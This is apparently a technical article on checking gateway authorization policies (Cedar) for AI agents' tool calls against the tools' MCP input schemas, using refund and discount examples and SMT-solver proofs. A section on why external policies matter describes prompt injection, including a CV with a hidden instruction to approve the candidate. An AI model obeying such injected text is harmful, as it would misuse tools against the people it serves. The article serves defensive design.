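# Checking security policies for AI agents' tool calls against the tools' input schemas

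## Tool calls, input schemas and policies

A language model produces only text. It becomes an agent when other software acts on that text, for instance by looking up an order, sending an email or moving money. Developers package such actions as tools, which are functions with a name and a list of arguments. A tool call is the agent's request to run a tool with particular arguments. Each tool has an input schema, a machine-readable description of the arguments it accepts. Many deployments add a policy, a set of rules evaluated outside the model that permits or denies each call.

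The schema defines exactly which arguments are well formed, and the policy assigns a decision to each of them. Because both are short and precise, it may be possible to prove statements about every valid request at once, for example that a junior employee can never issue a refund above some limit. Nobody can list in advance the arguments a model will produce, but such a proof needs no assumptions about how the model behaves.

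### The path of one call

An online shop's customer-service agent might have a tool named `process_refund`. The tool takes an `order_id` (a string), an `amount` in whole dollars (an integer from 1 to 10,000) and an optional `note`.

Agents commonly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for messages between AI applications and the servers that offer tools. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the project's main software kits when it released the July 28, 2026 version of the standard. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that matters here, starts with a listing. The client, meaning the application that hosts the model, sends a `tools/list` request, and the server answers with a definition of each tool: its name, a plain-language description and its input schema. The model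 works from these definitions. When its output selects a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the arguments in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

```json
{ "name": "process_refund",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "12345", "amount": 450 } }
```

In a deployment with a policy, this message first reaches a gateway, the component between agent and tools that enforces the rules. AWS's *Policy Overview*, which documents the AgentCore gateway from Amazon's cloud division, illustrates this step with a $450 refund. The gateway receives the tool call and a token with facts about the user the agent acts for. It combines them into an authorization request in which the user is the principal, the tool is the action, the gateway itself is the resource, and the arguments are the context. A policy engine evaluates the rules on that request and returns allow or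 deny. An allowed call goes on to the tool and runs.

Some program on this path must also check the arguments against the schema, and designs differ on where. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* recommends a strict mode that limits the model to generating arguments that fit the schema, followed by a second check in the tool's own handler, which runs after the gateway has made its decision. The MCP specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs, but a given server may not do so. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), treats secure behaviour as something that implementers must supply through careful coding and robust validation tools.

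The order of the two checks matters little if both read the same arguments, because a call runs only if it passes both. A malformed call that the policy allows still fails at the tool. But if no program enforces the schema, inputs that violate it can reach the tool, and a proof about schema-valid inputs doesn't cover them.

An agent may be able to retry a tool call that fails a check. Under MCP, a server reports an out-of-range value or a badly formatted date as an error that the model can use to adjust its arguments. An agent may therefore send several variants of a call during one task, including some that no developer would have thought to try.

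The July 2026 release added the tool's name to a header in HTTP requests. A gateway can therefore authorize calls without opening the message body if the policy only restricts which tools an agent may use. To enforce a rule about refund amounts, the gateway also needs the arguments, from either the body or the extra headers that a server can designate for individual parameters.

### What an input schema fixes

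MCP tools describe their inputs in JSON Schema, a standard vocabulary for stating what a piece of JSON must look like. The refund tool's schema might read:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string" },
    "amount":   { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 10000 },
    "note":     { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
  "additionalProperties": false
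}
```

In JSON, an object is a set of named fields with values, and `type` sets the kind of value each field may hold. JSON Schema's *Numeric types* defines an integer as any number whose fractional part is zero, so 450 and 450.0 are the same valid amount, but 450.5 and "450" in quotation marks both fail. `minimum` and `maximum` include their endpoints, so refunds of exactly $1 and exactly $10,000 are valid. `exclusiveMinimum` and `exclusiveMaximum` leave the endpoints out.

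JSON Schema's *object* explains that fields are optional unless the `required` list names them, so a refund without a note is valid. A refund whose note is `null` is invalid, because JSON Schema treats `null` as its own type, distinct from both a string and a missing field. Extra fields are valid by default. Without the last line of the schema above, a call could include `"override": true` and still pass, and the consequences would depend on what the tool's code did with the field. A schema can also use `enum` to restrict a field to a fixed list of values, such as "residential" and "business" for an address type.

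Until this year, MCP allowed only `type`, `properties` and `required` at the top level of an input schema. *Tools inputSchema & outputSchema Conform to JSON Schema 2020-12* (McBride and Hungerford, 2026) extended this to the rest of JSON Schema, as long as the input as a whole remains an object. Schemas can now include alternatives, conditions and references to shared definitions. One example in the paper is a lookup tool that accepts an `id` or a `name`, using the keyword `oneOf`, which requires exactly one alternative to match. A quick reader would probably misjudge which inputs this schema allows. A call with a valid `id` and a valid `name` fails, because both alternatives match. A call with a valid `name` and an invalid `id`, such as the number 5, passes, because the `name` alternative places no condition on `id`.

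### Why a well-formed call can still do harm

A schema describes the shape of a request. The MCP specification includes a sample tool, `execute_sql`, that takes a region and a database query, both strings. A query that deletes the customer table fits this schema, as does one that counts its rows. Similarly, a $9,000 refund on a $30 order is a valid input to `process_refund`, because the schema doesn't refer to the price of the order or the person asking.

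A model can produce such a call by mistake or because an outsider told it to. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page or a customer's email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs, where one candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve the application. Databases once had a similar weakness, where text typed into a web form could run as a command. Engineers fixed it by passing data separately from commands, so that the database never executes the data. David C doubts that an equivalent fix will ever exist for language models, because a model only predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from everything before it and makes no inherent distinction between instructions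 and data. He advises designers to assume that an attacker can make the model use any tool it has, and to limit the damage with deterministic safeguards that contain no language model.

That is the main argument for keeping the policy outside the model. A spending limit written into the model's standing instructions is text in the same stream, so injected text may defeat it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* makes the same argument and also favours keeping policy out of the tools' own code, where checks are more robust than instructions to the model but become hard to audit once they are spread over many services. AWS has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells the gateway it recommends. David C, who does not sell one, agrees on the central point, the need for controls that do not rely on the model.

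The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. AWS accepts that human approval will still have a role in critical operations. But it argues that relying on approval as the main control tires reviewers and loses much of the benefit of an autonomous agent.

An outside policy still has to meet two conditions to be useful. First, all of the agent's calls to the refund system must pass through the gateway, because the gateway can't apply the rules to calls that take another route. Second, the rules should rely, where possible, on facts that the model does not write. AWS makes this distinction in a bulk-discount example, where the customer's tier comes from the user's token, which the model cannot alter, while the order quantity comes from the model's tool call. Similarly, if managers are allowed larger refunds, the policy should check for manager status in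 the token, not in the tool's arguments.

### Permit, forbid and default deny

Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for authorization rules, is a convenient language for writing such policies down. A Cedar policy, in the account of AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, has three components. Its effect is either `permit` or `forbid`. Its scope names the principals, actions and resources that it concerns. Its condition, written with `when` or `unless`, can refer to the tool's arguments and to the facts in the user's token. (Cedar calls each such statement a policy; here "rule" means an individual statement and "policy" the whole set.)

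According to Cedar's documentation, the engine evaluates every rule for each request to true, false or an error. It denies the request if any `forbid` rule is true. Otherwise, it allows the request if any `permit` rule is true, and denies it if none is.

Under this procedure, the engine refuses a call unless some rule permits it ("default deny"), so an engine with no rules refuses every call. A single matching prohibition overrides any number of permissions ("forbid overrides permit"), so permissions added later can't weaken a `forbid` rule. The order of the rules makes no difference. AWS reports proving all three properties of Cedar's decision procedure with automated reasoning.

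Cedar skips any rule whose evaluation fails, so a `forbid` rule that produces an error does not block the request. Suppose a rule forbids refunds whose note contains a certain word, but its author forgot that the note is optional. On a call without a note, the rule produces an error, Cedar ignores the rule, and a `permit` rule may let the call through. Cedar's designers considered denying every request on which any rule fails, but decided against it because adding one faulty rule to a hundred working ones could then shut down a whole application. Cedar lists the errors in its response, so an application can choose to be stricter.

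The shop's refund policy has two rules. Rule 1 allows amounts below 500. Rule 2 allows amounts above 500 for managers and denies them for everyone else. Rule 2 takes two statements in Cedar, because a `forbid` never grants anything, even to the people whom its `unless` clause exempts:

```
// Rule 1
permit (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };

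// Rule 2, for managers
permit (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 500 &&
       principal.hasTag("role") &&
       principal.getTag("role") == "manager" };

// Rule 2, for everyone else
forbid (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 500 }
unless { principal.hasTag("role") &&
         principal.getTag("role") == "manager" };
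```

A clerk's request for $450 satisfies Rule 1 and no prohibition, so the engine allows it. A clerk's request for $2,000 matches the `forbid` statement, so the engine denies it, but it allows the same request from a manager. Default deny would have blocked the clerk's $2,000 request even without the `forbid`, since no `permit` covers it, but the `forbid` also overrides any `permit` added later. Each decision here depends on a single request, although AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* also describes rules that depend on earlier calls in the session.

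### Tests, proofs and SMT solvers

The usual way to check such a policy is to submit test requests, such as a clerk's $450, a clerk's $2,000 and a manager's $2,000, and compare each decision with the expected one. The results cover only the requests tested. With 10,000 amounts and two kinds of user, there are 20,000 combinations, which a computer can easily test. But `order_id` is a string of any length, so the number of valid inputs is unlimited, and testing the 20,000 combinations is enough only if someone has established that the rules ignore `order_id` and `note`. A second amount field with the same range would raise the count to 200 million, and a rule about how an order number begins would make the list of inputs to test infinite.

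An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver avoids enumeration by reasoning about conditions directly. It takes a formula with unknowns and looks for values that make the formula true. The formula can join conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and the "theories" are built-in rules about integers, strings and other kinds of data. The solver returns suitable values, establishes that none exist, or stops without an answer. For example, given that a number is at least 50 and also less than 50, it reports a contradiction without trying any numbers.

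A solver proves that a claim holds for every input by searching for an input on which it fails and finding none. For example, the bulk-discount rule in AWS's article permits the discount for platinum customers who order at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition or seasonal products. Suppose the shop claims that no order under 50 items gets the discount. The solver looks for a combination of tier, quantity and products that satisfies the rule with a quantity below 50. None exists, so the claim holds for every possible order. If the shop also claims that no order above 1,000 items gets the discount, the solver can return a counterexample, which is a request on which the claim fails, with a platinum customer, a quantity of 1,001 and an empty list of products. A developer can replay that request at the gateway.

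All this can happen before the agent goes live. In *ActGov* (2026), a research system in which a language model drafts the policies, the Z3 solver checks candidate policies during preparation, so live calls do not have to wait for the solver. Tests still have one advantage over this method, in that they run the deployed software, whereas a solver works on a formula that represents it.

The formula has to include the tool's input schema along with the rules, so that the solver considers only valid requests. The counterexample above contained an order with no products. If the discount tool's schema requires at least one product, that request is malformed and the counterexample is a false alarm, even though the claim is still false for an order of 1,001 ordinary items.

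## Stating what it means for a policy to cover every valid input

A solver can only check an exact claim, and "the refund policy is correct" is too vague. A shop owner who says it probably means that every request falls under at least one rule, that improper refunds never go through, and that proper ones do. A policy can meet one of these conditions and fail the others, so each needs its own definition.

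### Requests, rules and the permit set

Let V be the set of schema-valid inputs for one tool. For `process_refund`, V contains every combination of an order number, a whole-dollar amount from 1 to 10,000 and an optional note. The refund rules also depend on the user's role, so the definitions below apply to requests. A request is an input from V together with the facts about the user the agent acts for, and R is the set of all requests.

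A rule "matches" a request if it evaluates to true, not to false or an error. Let A be the set of requests that at least one `permit` rule matches, and F the set that at least one `forbid` rule matches. Because a `forbid` overrides any `permit`, the permit set of a policy P is sem(P) = A ∖ F, the requests in A that are not in F. The name sem(P) comes from *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026). *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026), a paper on proving Cedar's analysis tools correct, defines authorization the same way but adds a store of facts about users and resources to each request. In the shop's case, that store would hold the user's role.

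Two more sets, B and G, describe what the shop wants. B contains the requests that the safety requirement rules out, which here are refunds above $500 by anyone who isn't a manager. G contains the requests that should pass, which are all refunds below $500 and all refunds by managers. A clerk's refund of exactly $500 is in neither set, because the shop never decided what should happen to it. Somebody has to write B and G separately from the rules, because if they copied the rules' conditions, the policy would pass every check, including the ones it should fail.

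### Coverage and the amount 500

A policy has coverage if every request matches at least one rule, that is, if A ∪ F = R. The requests that match none, R ∖ (A ∪ F), are undecided.

Network engineers have long had a similar notion for firewalls, which accept or discard packets according to a list of rules. In *Hardness of Firewall Analysis*, Elmallah and Gouda say that a firewall ignores a packet that matches no rule, and they call a firewall complete if it ignores no packets. A firewall applies the first rule that matches, so its designer can always make it complete by adding a catch-all rule at the end. This doesn't carry over to Cedar, where order has no effect and a catch-all `forbid` would override every `permit` and refuse every request.

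The shop's refund policy does not have coverage, because neither rule handles a request for exactly $500. Rule 1 requires an amount below 500 and both statements of Rule 2 require an amount above 500, so all of them evaluate to false, whatever the user's role. Rule 1 handles 499 of the 10,000 possible amounts and Rule 2 handles 9,500, which leaves one. The gap still contains an unlimited number of requests, because the order number and the note can be anything. A tester who picked amounts at random would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting it on each try.

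Cedar denies the request under default deny, even if the user is a manager who could have refunded $499 or $501. Its response differs slightly from its response to a clerk's $2,000 request, because Cedar lists the rules that determined each decision and that list is empty for a denial by default. An operator could therefore find the gap in the logs, but only after an agent had made such a request.

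Boundary mistakes like this are easy to make. In an example from AWS's documentation, the requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the rule's condition is `amount < 500`, which blocks a refund of exactly $500. The example has no second rule for larger amounts, so the mismatch is between the rule and the requirement it implements.

Test results alone can't establish coverage when the number of inputs is unlimited. *ToolGuardian* (2026) treats agreement with a benchmark as a reason for more confidence in its rules for agents' interactions with tools, but not as proof that the rules are complete over all possible tools or workflows. *Soteria* (2026), which verifies an agent's plan before the plan runs, does use a proof, and the condition it proves has the same form as coverage. A *Soteria* plan is a set of states with conditions, called guards, on the steps that lead out of each state.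 At every state except the final ones, the facts known about the state must imply that at least one guard is true. Otherwise, the plan can reach a dead end where no step is possible.

### Safety and usefulness

A policy P is safe if sem(P) ∩ B = ∅, meaning it permits no request that the safety requirement rules out. It is useful if G ⊆ sem(P), meaning it permits every request that should pass.

The refund policy is safe, because its `forbid` statement matches every request in B. It isn't useful in this strict sense, because a manager's $500 refund belongs to G and the engine refuses it. A single `forbid` rule with no conditions is also safe and has coverage, but it permits nothing. A verifier that checked only safety would approve it. Elmallah and Gouda define a weaker property for firewalls, "adequacy", which in one version requires that the firewall accept at least one packet. A similar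 check would reject the unconditional `forbid` rule, but the refund policy would pass, so adequacy can't replace checking all of G.

None of these three properties implies another. Each policy below has exactly one of them:

| Policy | Coverage | Safety | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit amounts of 500 or more; forbid amounts below 500 | Yes | No: a clerk can refund $2,000 | No: a clerk can't refund $450 |
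| No rules at all | No | Yes | No |
| Permit amounts below 5,000 for anyone, and any amount for managers | No: a clerk's $7,000 matches no rule | No: a clerk can refund $2,000 | Yes |

An author who reversed a comparison sign would get the first policy. It decides every request, but nearly all of its decisions for clerks are wrong.

A policy can have any two of these properties without the third. Forbidding everything gives coverage and safety without usefulness, and permitting everything gives coverage and usefulness without safety. If the shop keeps only two permissions, one for amounts below $500 and one for managers at any amount, its policy is safe and useful but lacks coverage, because a clerk's $2,000 request matches no rule.

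### Vacuous rules and evaluation errors

The definitions so far concern the policy as a whole. A policy may satisfy all three and still contain a broken rule.

Let M(r) be the set of requests that rule r matches. A rule is vacuous if it never applies, so that M(r) = ∅, or if its condition is true for every request to the tool, so that M(r) = R. In AWS's example of the first kind, a rule permits refunds for customers whose tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum", which no customer satisfies, because the author wrote "and" instead of "or". In its example of the second, a rule permits a bulk discount if the order quantity is at least 100 or below 100, which is true of every order. A condition that makes no difference is usually a sign of a mistake, though an author may sometimes want an unconditional rule.

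If a `permit` rule never applies, users lose some functionality. A `forbid` rule that never applies is worse, because people rely on a limit that doesn't exist.

A rule can also match many requests and still change no decision. In another example from AWS, one rule permits gold customers' refunds below $100, and a second forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Neither rule is vacuous on its own, but every request the first one matches is also in F, so the permission has no effect. A checker has to analyze the rules together to find this kind of fault.

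A policy is free from evaluation errors if none of its rules produces an error on any request in R. Torlak lists the possible causes: values of the wrong type, references to missing fields or records, and arithmetic overflow, where a result is too large for the number format. Coverage does not rule out these errors, because a request that causes an error in one rule may still match another.

Since Cedar skips a rule that fails, a single error can remove every limit in that rule. Suppose a `forbid` rule applies if the note contains "test" or the amount is above 500. On a call without a note, the rule fails before Cedar checks the amount, so a $2,000 refund goes through if another rule permits it. Checking the rules against a schema before deployment catches many such mistakes, and AWS does this for policies it generates from natural language.

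### Inclusion and equivalence

We can compare two policies for the same tool through their permit sets. If sem(P₁) ⊆ sem(P₂), then P₂ permits everything P₁ permits. If sem(P₁) = sem(P₂), the policies are equivalent. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, which announces an open-source toolkit for these comparisons, classifies a changed policy as equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, meaning that each policy permits something the other denies.

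The announcement gives the example of an edit to a photo-sharing policy. The original policy has a single rule that lets people view and comment on their own photos and on anybody's public PNG or JPEG files. A developer splits it into three rules for readability: one permission for owners, one for image files, and a `forbid` on private photos. The new version is less permissive, though it looks equivalent, because the `forbid` also blocks owners from their own private photos. When the developer replaces the `forbid` with an `unless` clause on the image-file permission, the two policies become equivalent.

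Equivalence in this sense ignores why a request is denied, which matters for coverage. Deleting the `forbid` statement from the refund policy leaves the permit set unchanged, but a clerk's requests above $500 become undecided instead of explicitly refused. If a developer removed the statement as redundant, an equivalence check would find no difference, even though the policy had lost an explicit limit.

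Elmallah and Gouda's definition would expose the change, because it treats two firewalls as equivalent only if they accept, discard and ignore the same packets. Cedar offers a partial remedy in its symbolic compiler, which turns rules into formulas. Besides comparing whole policies, the compiler can compare the requests that two individual rules match, regardless of their effect, which is useful for prohibitions. For example, a policy containing only a `forbid` on amounts above 500 is equivalent to one containing only a `forbid` on amounts above 5,000, because both permit nothing, but the two rules match different requests.

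The compiler's documentation lists eleven such properties. Coverage isn't among them, but it can be expressed using one of them, the property that a policy allows every request. Changing every `forbid` to `permit` in a copy of the policy, used only for analysis, makes the copy permit exactly the requests in A ∪ F. The original policy therefore has coverage if and only if the copy allows every request.

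### How the answer depends on the set of inputs

Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announces a verifier for the Common Expression Language (CEL), another language for writing conditions in policies. One of its examples concerns network ports, the numbers that direct traffic to different services on a computer. An engineer assumes that every request will use either a low port or a high one, and writes:

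```
request.port > 1024 || request.port <= 80
```

The two vertical bars mean "or". When asked whether this is true for all inputs, the verifier reports that it isn't and returns port 81 as a counterexample. Port 81 is only the first failure. The condition is false for every port from 81 to 1024, so the gap holds 1024 − 80 = 944 ports. Among them is 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic. (Google's text describes the low ports as "under 80", while its code includes 80. Had the code followed the text, the gap would hold 945 ports.)

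The verifier searched all integers. If a schema limited ports to the range from 1 to 65,535, the same 944 values would still fail the condition. If it allowed only 22, 80 and 8080, every valid input would satisfy the condition, and reporting 81 as a failure would be a false alarm. Adding 443 to that list would introduce a valid input that fails. The result depends on which inputs are valid even when the rule stays the same, so a report that "the condition covers all inputs" means little unless it specifies the set of inputs.

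Whether a policy covers every valid input depends on the type of number the schema accepts as well as the range. Suppose one refund rule handles amounts up to $499 and another handles amounts from $500, so together they cover every whole-dollar amount. If the shop later changes the schema to accept cents, a refund of $499.50 matches neither rule, even though the policy hasn't changed.

Choosing too large a set of inputs is usually safer than choosing one that is too small. If a policy has coverage over all integers, it also has coverage over any smaller range, and the same holds for safety, usefulness and freedom from errors. Too large a set can cause false alarms, but with too small a set, a proof can succeed even though some real calls fall outside the set.

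A check for rules that never apply can miss a fault when its set of inputs is too large, rather than too small. For example, a rule that forbids refunds above $10,000 matches many integers, so a check over all integers finds nothing wrong with it. But the refund schema already limits amounts to $10,000, so the rule matches no schema-valid input.

Authors can also narrow the set deliberately by writing `assume` statements in Google's verifier, which then proves an assertion only for the inputs that satisfy them. In one example, the author assumes that a request has no approval and does not come from an administrator, and asserts that the policy refuses it. The assumptions describe B, and the assertion is the safety property. The verifier finds that a privileged program can still enter the production system. If two assumptions contradict each other, however, no input satisfies both, so every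 assertion counts as proved.

### Default deny and default allow

Under default allow, the opposite of default deny, a call runs unless some rule forbids it. The permit set is then R ∖ F instead of A ∖ F. These two sets differ by exactly the undecided requests, so if a policy has coverage, both defaults give the same decisions.

For the refund policy, the two conventions disagree only at $500, where default deny refuses the refund to everyone, including managers, and default allow grants it to anyone. A clerk gains little from default allow here, since the rules already allow $499. The choice of convention matters more if the shop deletes the `forbid` statement. The permit set stays the same under default deny, but default allow now lets a clerk, or an attacker who has injected instructions into the agent's input, obtain a $10,000 refund.

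Any system without an outside policy is default allow in practice. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes this arrangement in τ-bench and τ²-bench, two benchmarks for agents that use tools. Some of the tools there change records in response to any well-formed call, and the rules appear only in a document the model is told to follow. If the model overlooks a rule and cancels a non-refundable reservation, the cancellation succeeds.

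Under default deny, the engine refuses undecided requests, so they can make the policy less useful but can't violate the safety requirement. That's normally the better failure, because a manager who can't refund $500 will probably complain and the shop can then fix the rule, whereas the recipient of a wrongly approved refund has no reason to report it.

This argument assumes that a refusal does no harm. Massacci, a security researcher at the University of Trento, identifies the assumption that denied access is a safe state as a hypothesis behind the usual case for default deny. That is reasonable for refunds, but less so for a tool that blocks a stolen bank card, because each refused call leaves the thief able to spend. For such a tool, the requests in G deserve as much attention as those in B.

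Default deny does not protect against a `permit` rule that is too broad, because the default applies only to requests that no rule matches. AWS's discount rule for quantities of "at least 100 or below 100" matches every request, so every customer gets the discount unless a `forbid` rule also matches.

Adding a condition to a rule can broaden it, even though the longer rule may look stricter. In another AWS example, a discount rule excludes orders that contain limited-edition products. A developer changes it so that the exclusion applies only to those orders with more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule refused, now gets the discount. Both versions can cover all the requests the shop cares about, and an inclusion check will show that the new one permits more. Whether the extra discounts are acceptable depends on B, which the shop has to supply.

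## Translating a tool's schema into logic

All the properties defined so far refer to a set of valid requests. SMT solvers don't accept JSON Schema, so that set must be translated into a form they can use. For Cedar policies, the translation has two stages. A generator turns the tool's JSON Schema into a Cedar schema, which declares the type of every value a rule can mention. Cedar's symbolic compiler then turns the Cedar schema and the rules into a formula. The first stage loses information, which affects how far a later proof can be trusted.

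### One action and one record per tool

The generator is open source (Cedar, 2025) and takes two inputs. The first is the server's response to a `tools/list` request, which contains each tool's input schema. The second is a short file in which the developer declares who makes the calls and what receives them, because the tool listing contains neither. The file can also declare facts that accompany every call, such as the time and the caller's network address.

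The documentation's example includes a tool named `allocate_time`, which reserves a time slot for a task. Its input schema is:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "hours_needed": { "type": "integer" },
    "priority":     { "type": "integer" }
  },
  "required": ["hours_needed"]
}
```

The generator produces a record type for the tool's inputs:

```
type allocate_timeInput = {
  "hours_needed": Long,
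  "priority"?: Long
};
```

It also declares an action for the tool. A `User` performs this action on an `McpServer`. In the request's context, `input` holds the record, and `session` holds the time and network address from the developer's file.

Each tool gets its own action, so a rule can name the tool it applies to, and the solver excludes calls that pass `hours_needed` to some other tool. Both integer fields become `Long`, Cedar's 64-bit integer type, which ranges from about −9.2 quintillion to 9.2 quintillion. The question mark after `priority` marks the field as optional, because the JSON Schema doesn't list it under `required`. By default, the generator leaves out the tool's output schema, which doesn't affect a decision made before the tool runs.

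The solver now treats a call to `allocate_time` as a few unknowns. `hours_needed` is any 64-bit integer, and `priority` is either missing or any 64-bit integer. The record also lets Cedar validate the rules before any solver runs. Validation rejects a rule that misspells `priority` or reads the field without first testing that it exists.

The same steps turn the refund tool's schema into a record with a `String` for `order_id`, a `Long` for `amount` and an optional `String` for `note`. The record doesn't include the schema's limits of 1 and 10,000.

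### The mapping in AgentCore

AgentCore, the AWS gateway from the earlier examples, also generates a Cedar schema from its tools and accepts only policies that validate against it. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a string becomes `String`, an integer becomes `Long`, a boolean becomes `Bool` and a number becomes `Decimal`. Policies can read the tool's arguments but, unlike in the open-source example, they can't read a separate record of session facts.

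The facts available about the user depend on how the gateway authenticates callers. With OAuth, a common standard for login tokens, the user's role arrives as a tag, which the refund policy's manager rule checks. With IAM, AWS's own identity system, users have no tags, so the rule would have to match managers by the text of their identifiers.

AWS's *Limitations* lists several restrictions that affect the translation. `Decimal` values have at most four decimal places and a limited range. Cedar has no regular expressions, which JSON Schema's `pattern` keyword uses to describe strings. It has only the `like` operator, in which `*` stands for any text. If the shop's order numbers consist of "ORD-" followed by eight digits, a rule can require the prefix with `like "ORD-*"`, but "ORD-hello" also passes.

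The Cedar schema must also stay under 400 KB. This limit covers all the tools on all the gateways that share a policy engine, combined. The schema's size depends on the number of tools and how complicated their inputs are. A company that exceeds the limit has to remove tools or divide its gateways among several engines.

The open-source generator handles numbers differently. The documentation for version 0.6.0 of Cedar's JavaScript package lists `Long` as the default type for a JSON `number` and `Decimal` as an option. Two teams using Cedar software could therefore translate the same tool listing and get different sets of possible amounts.

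### What the translation keeps and drops

The generator's sample program reads tool listings with a separate library, *mcp-tools-sdk 0.3.0*. The library's code shows which parts of a JSON Schema it takes in. Any part it doesn't take in can't reach the Cedar schema by this route.

| In the tool's schema | What the parser keeps | Effect on the set of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| `minimum` and `maximum` | Nothing | Too large |
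| `pattern` and `minLength` | Nothing | Too large |
| `minItems` on a list | Nothing | Too large |
| `enum` on an integer | Nothing | Too large |
| `enum` on a string | The list of values | Depends on the generator |
| `anyOf` or `oneOf` in a field without a `type` | The alternatives | Depends on the generator |
| A nested object | Its fields, and which are required | Same losses inside each field |
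| Undeclared fields at the top level | Nothing | Too small if the schema allows them |

Some of these losses bring back false alarms from the earlier examples. The discount tool's schema could require at least one product, but the parser ignores `minItems`, so a solver could still return an order with an empty list. A schema could also restrict a network port to 22, 80 or 8080, but the parser reads `enum` only on strings. It would treat the port as an arbitrary integer, and the solver could again report port 81.

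The parser gives the string formats for dates, durations, IP addresses and decimal numbers their own types, but turns other formats, such as email addresses, into plain strings. It assigns IPv4 and IPv6 addresses the same type, so a field restricted to IPv4 loses that restriction.

The result for enumerations and unions is less certain. A union is a field that can hold one of several types, such as a note that may be text or `null`. The parser keeps the alternatives but treats `oneOf` like `anyOf`, so it loses the condition that exactly one must match. Cedar's schema grammar has no union type, but it has entity types with a fixed list of names, which might suit a string enumeration. Neither the parser's code nor the generator's documentation shows which Cedar type an enumeration or a union becomes, and AWS's description of its mapping doesn't mention enumerations, bounds, lists, nested objects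 or unions. A developer who depends on one of these should inspect the generated schema.

By default, the open-source generator turns each nested object into an entity, Cedar's term for an object with its own identity, but an option makes it produce plain records instead. If a nested object accepts arbitrary extra fields of a stated type, the generator represents those fields as tags.

The parser doesn't read `additionalProperties` at the top level, so the generated Cedar record contains only the declared fields, whether the schema bans or allows others. For a tool with no parameters, the record is empty even if the schema is `{ "type": "object" }`. Because that schema accepts any object, Model Context Protocol recommends explicitly banning extra fields for such tools, but the ban doesn't change the record.

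These findings apply to version 0.3.0 of the parser. Cedar's *mcp-tools-sdk 0.4.0*, a later release, may handle some of these keywords differently.

### Wider and narrower translations

Let V be the set of schema-valid inputs and T the set of inputs that the translation describes. If V ⊆ T, the translation is wider than the schema. A wider translation can cause false alarms, but safety proofs remain valid. If T ⊆ V, the translation is narrower, and the solver can prove a claim that is false for some inputs in V.

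The refund tool's translation is wider than its schema. It allows any 64-bit integer as an amount, while the schema allows only 10,000 of them. The schema also bans extra fields, so every field in a valid input is in the record. The translation of `allocate_time` is narrower than its schema, which accepts fields that the record lacks and sets no maximum number of hours. The schema therefore accepts 10,000,000,000,000,000,000 hours, which doesn't fit in a `Long`.

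Translating numbers too narrowly can produce a false proof. In the earlier refund example, one rule applies to amounts up to $499 and the other to amounts from $500. If the shop changes `amount` from `integer` to `number` so that it can refund cents, the open-source generator still translates it to `Long` by default. The solver then checks only whole dollars and proves that the rules have coverage, although $499.50 matches neither. With `Decimal`, it would find the gap from $499.0001 to $499.9999. But `Decimal` is also narrower than JSON's numbers. If the author extended the first rule to $499.9999, the solver would prove coverage again, even though a schema-valid call for $499.99995 would match neither rule.

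Whether such a call can do harm depends on how the gateway converts it into a Cedar request for the engine to evaluate. If the gateway refuses every call that it can't convert exactly, the unchecked inputs never reach the tool. But if it rounds 499.50 to 499, the engine approves a payment of 499 and the tool pays 499.50.

Judging by its error messages, Cedar's *mcp-tools-sdk 0.3.0* can refuse many such calls, including those with integers that don't fit in 64 bits, strings outside an enumeration, values that match no alternative of a union, or unexpected fields. These checks help only if the gateway runs them. If it forwards undeclared fields instead, a refund call could include `"override": true`, and no rule could forbid it, because Cedar's validation rejects rules that mention undeclared fields. A proof that clerks can't refund more than $500 would still hold for `amount`, but it wouldn't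 show what the tool does with `override`.

### A refund of minus 50 dollars

Suppose the shop asks the solver whether the refund policy ever permits an amount below $1. The schema rules out such amounts, so the answer should be no. But the translation has dropped the minimum, so the solver can return a clerk's request for −50 as an example. Rule 1 permits this request because −50 is less than 500, and the `forbid` statement applies only to amounts above 500.

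If a program checks the arguments against the full schema before the tool runs, this is a false alarm. The policy permits the call, but the schema check rejects it, and no money moves. *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026) describes a demonstration that works this way. All calls to a bank-transfer tool pass through a gateway that isn't configured to check them against the schema. The tool's server checks them before anything reaches the ledger.

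If no program enforces the minimum, the counterexample reveals a real vulnerability. The tool receives −50 and, depending on its code, might fail, record a meaningless refund or charge the customer $50. Cedar's own library doesn't enforce the minimum, because its parser never reads `minimum`.

The shop can remove the alarm by adding the missing condition, 1 ≤ amount ≤ 10,000, to the formula. The solver then finds no permitted amount below $1. However, this proof holds only where some program enforces the schema's bounds. The policy's main safety property, that only managers can refund more than $500, does not depend on those bounds because it holds for every `Long`. It would still hold if the server failed to check the maximum and let a request for $20,000 through.

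It makes sense to test each safety claim on the wider set first and add bounds only where the claim fails without them, because this gives the shop a list of the bounds that its software must enforce. Checks for rules that never apply, however, need the bounds from the start. For example, a rule that forbids refunds above $10,000 appears to apply to some calls until the formula includes the maximum.

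### Deciding whether one schema contains another

To confirm that a translation is wider than the original schema, a developer can convert the translated record back into a JSON Schema and check whether it accepts everything the original accepts. Researchers call this the inclusion, or subschema, problem.

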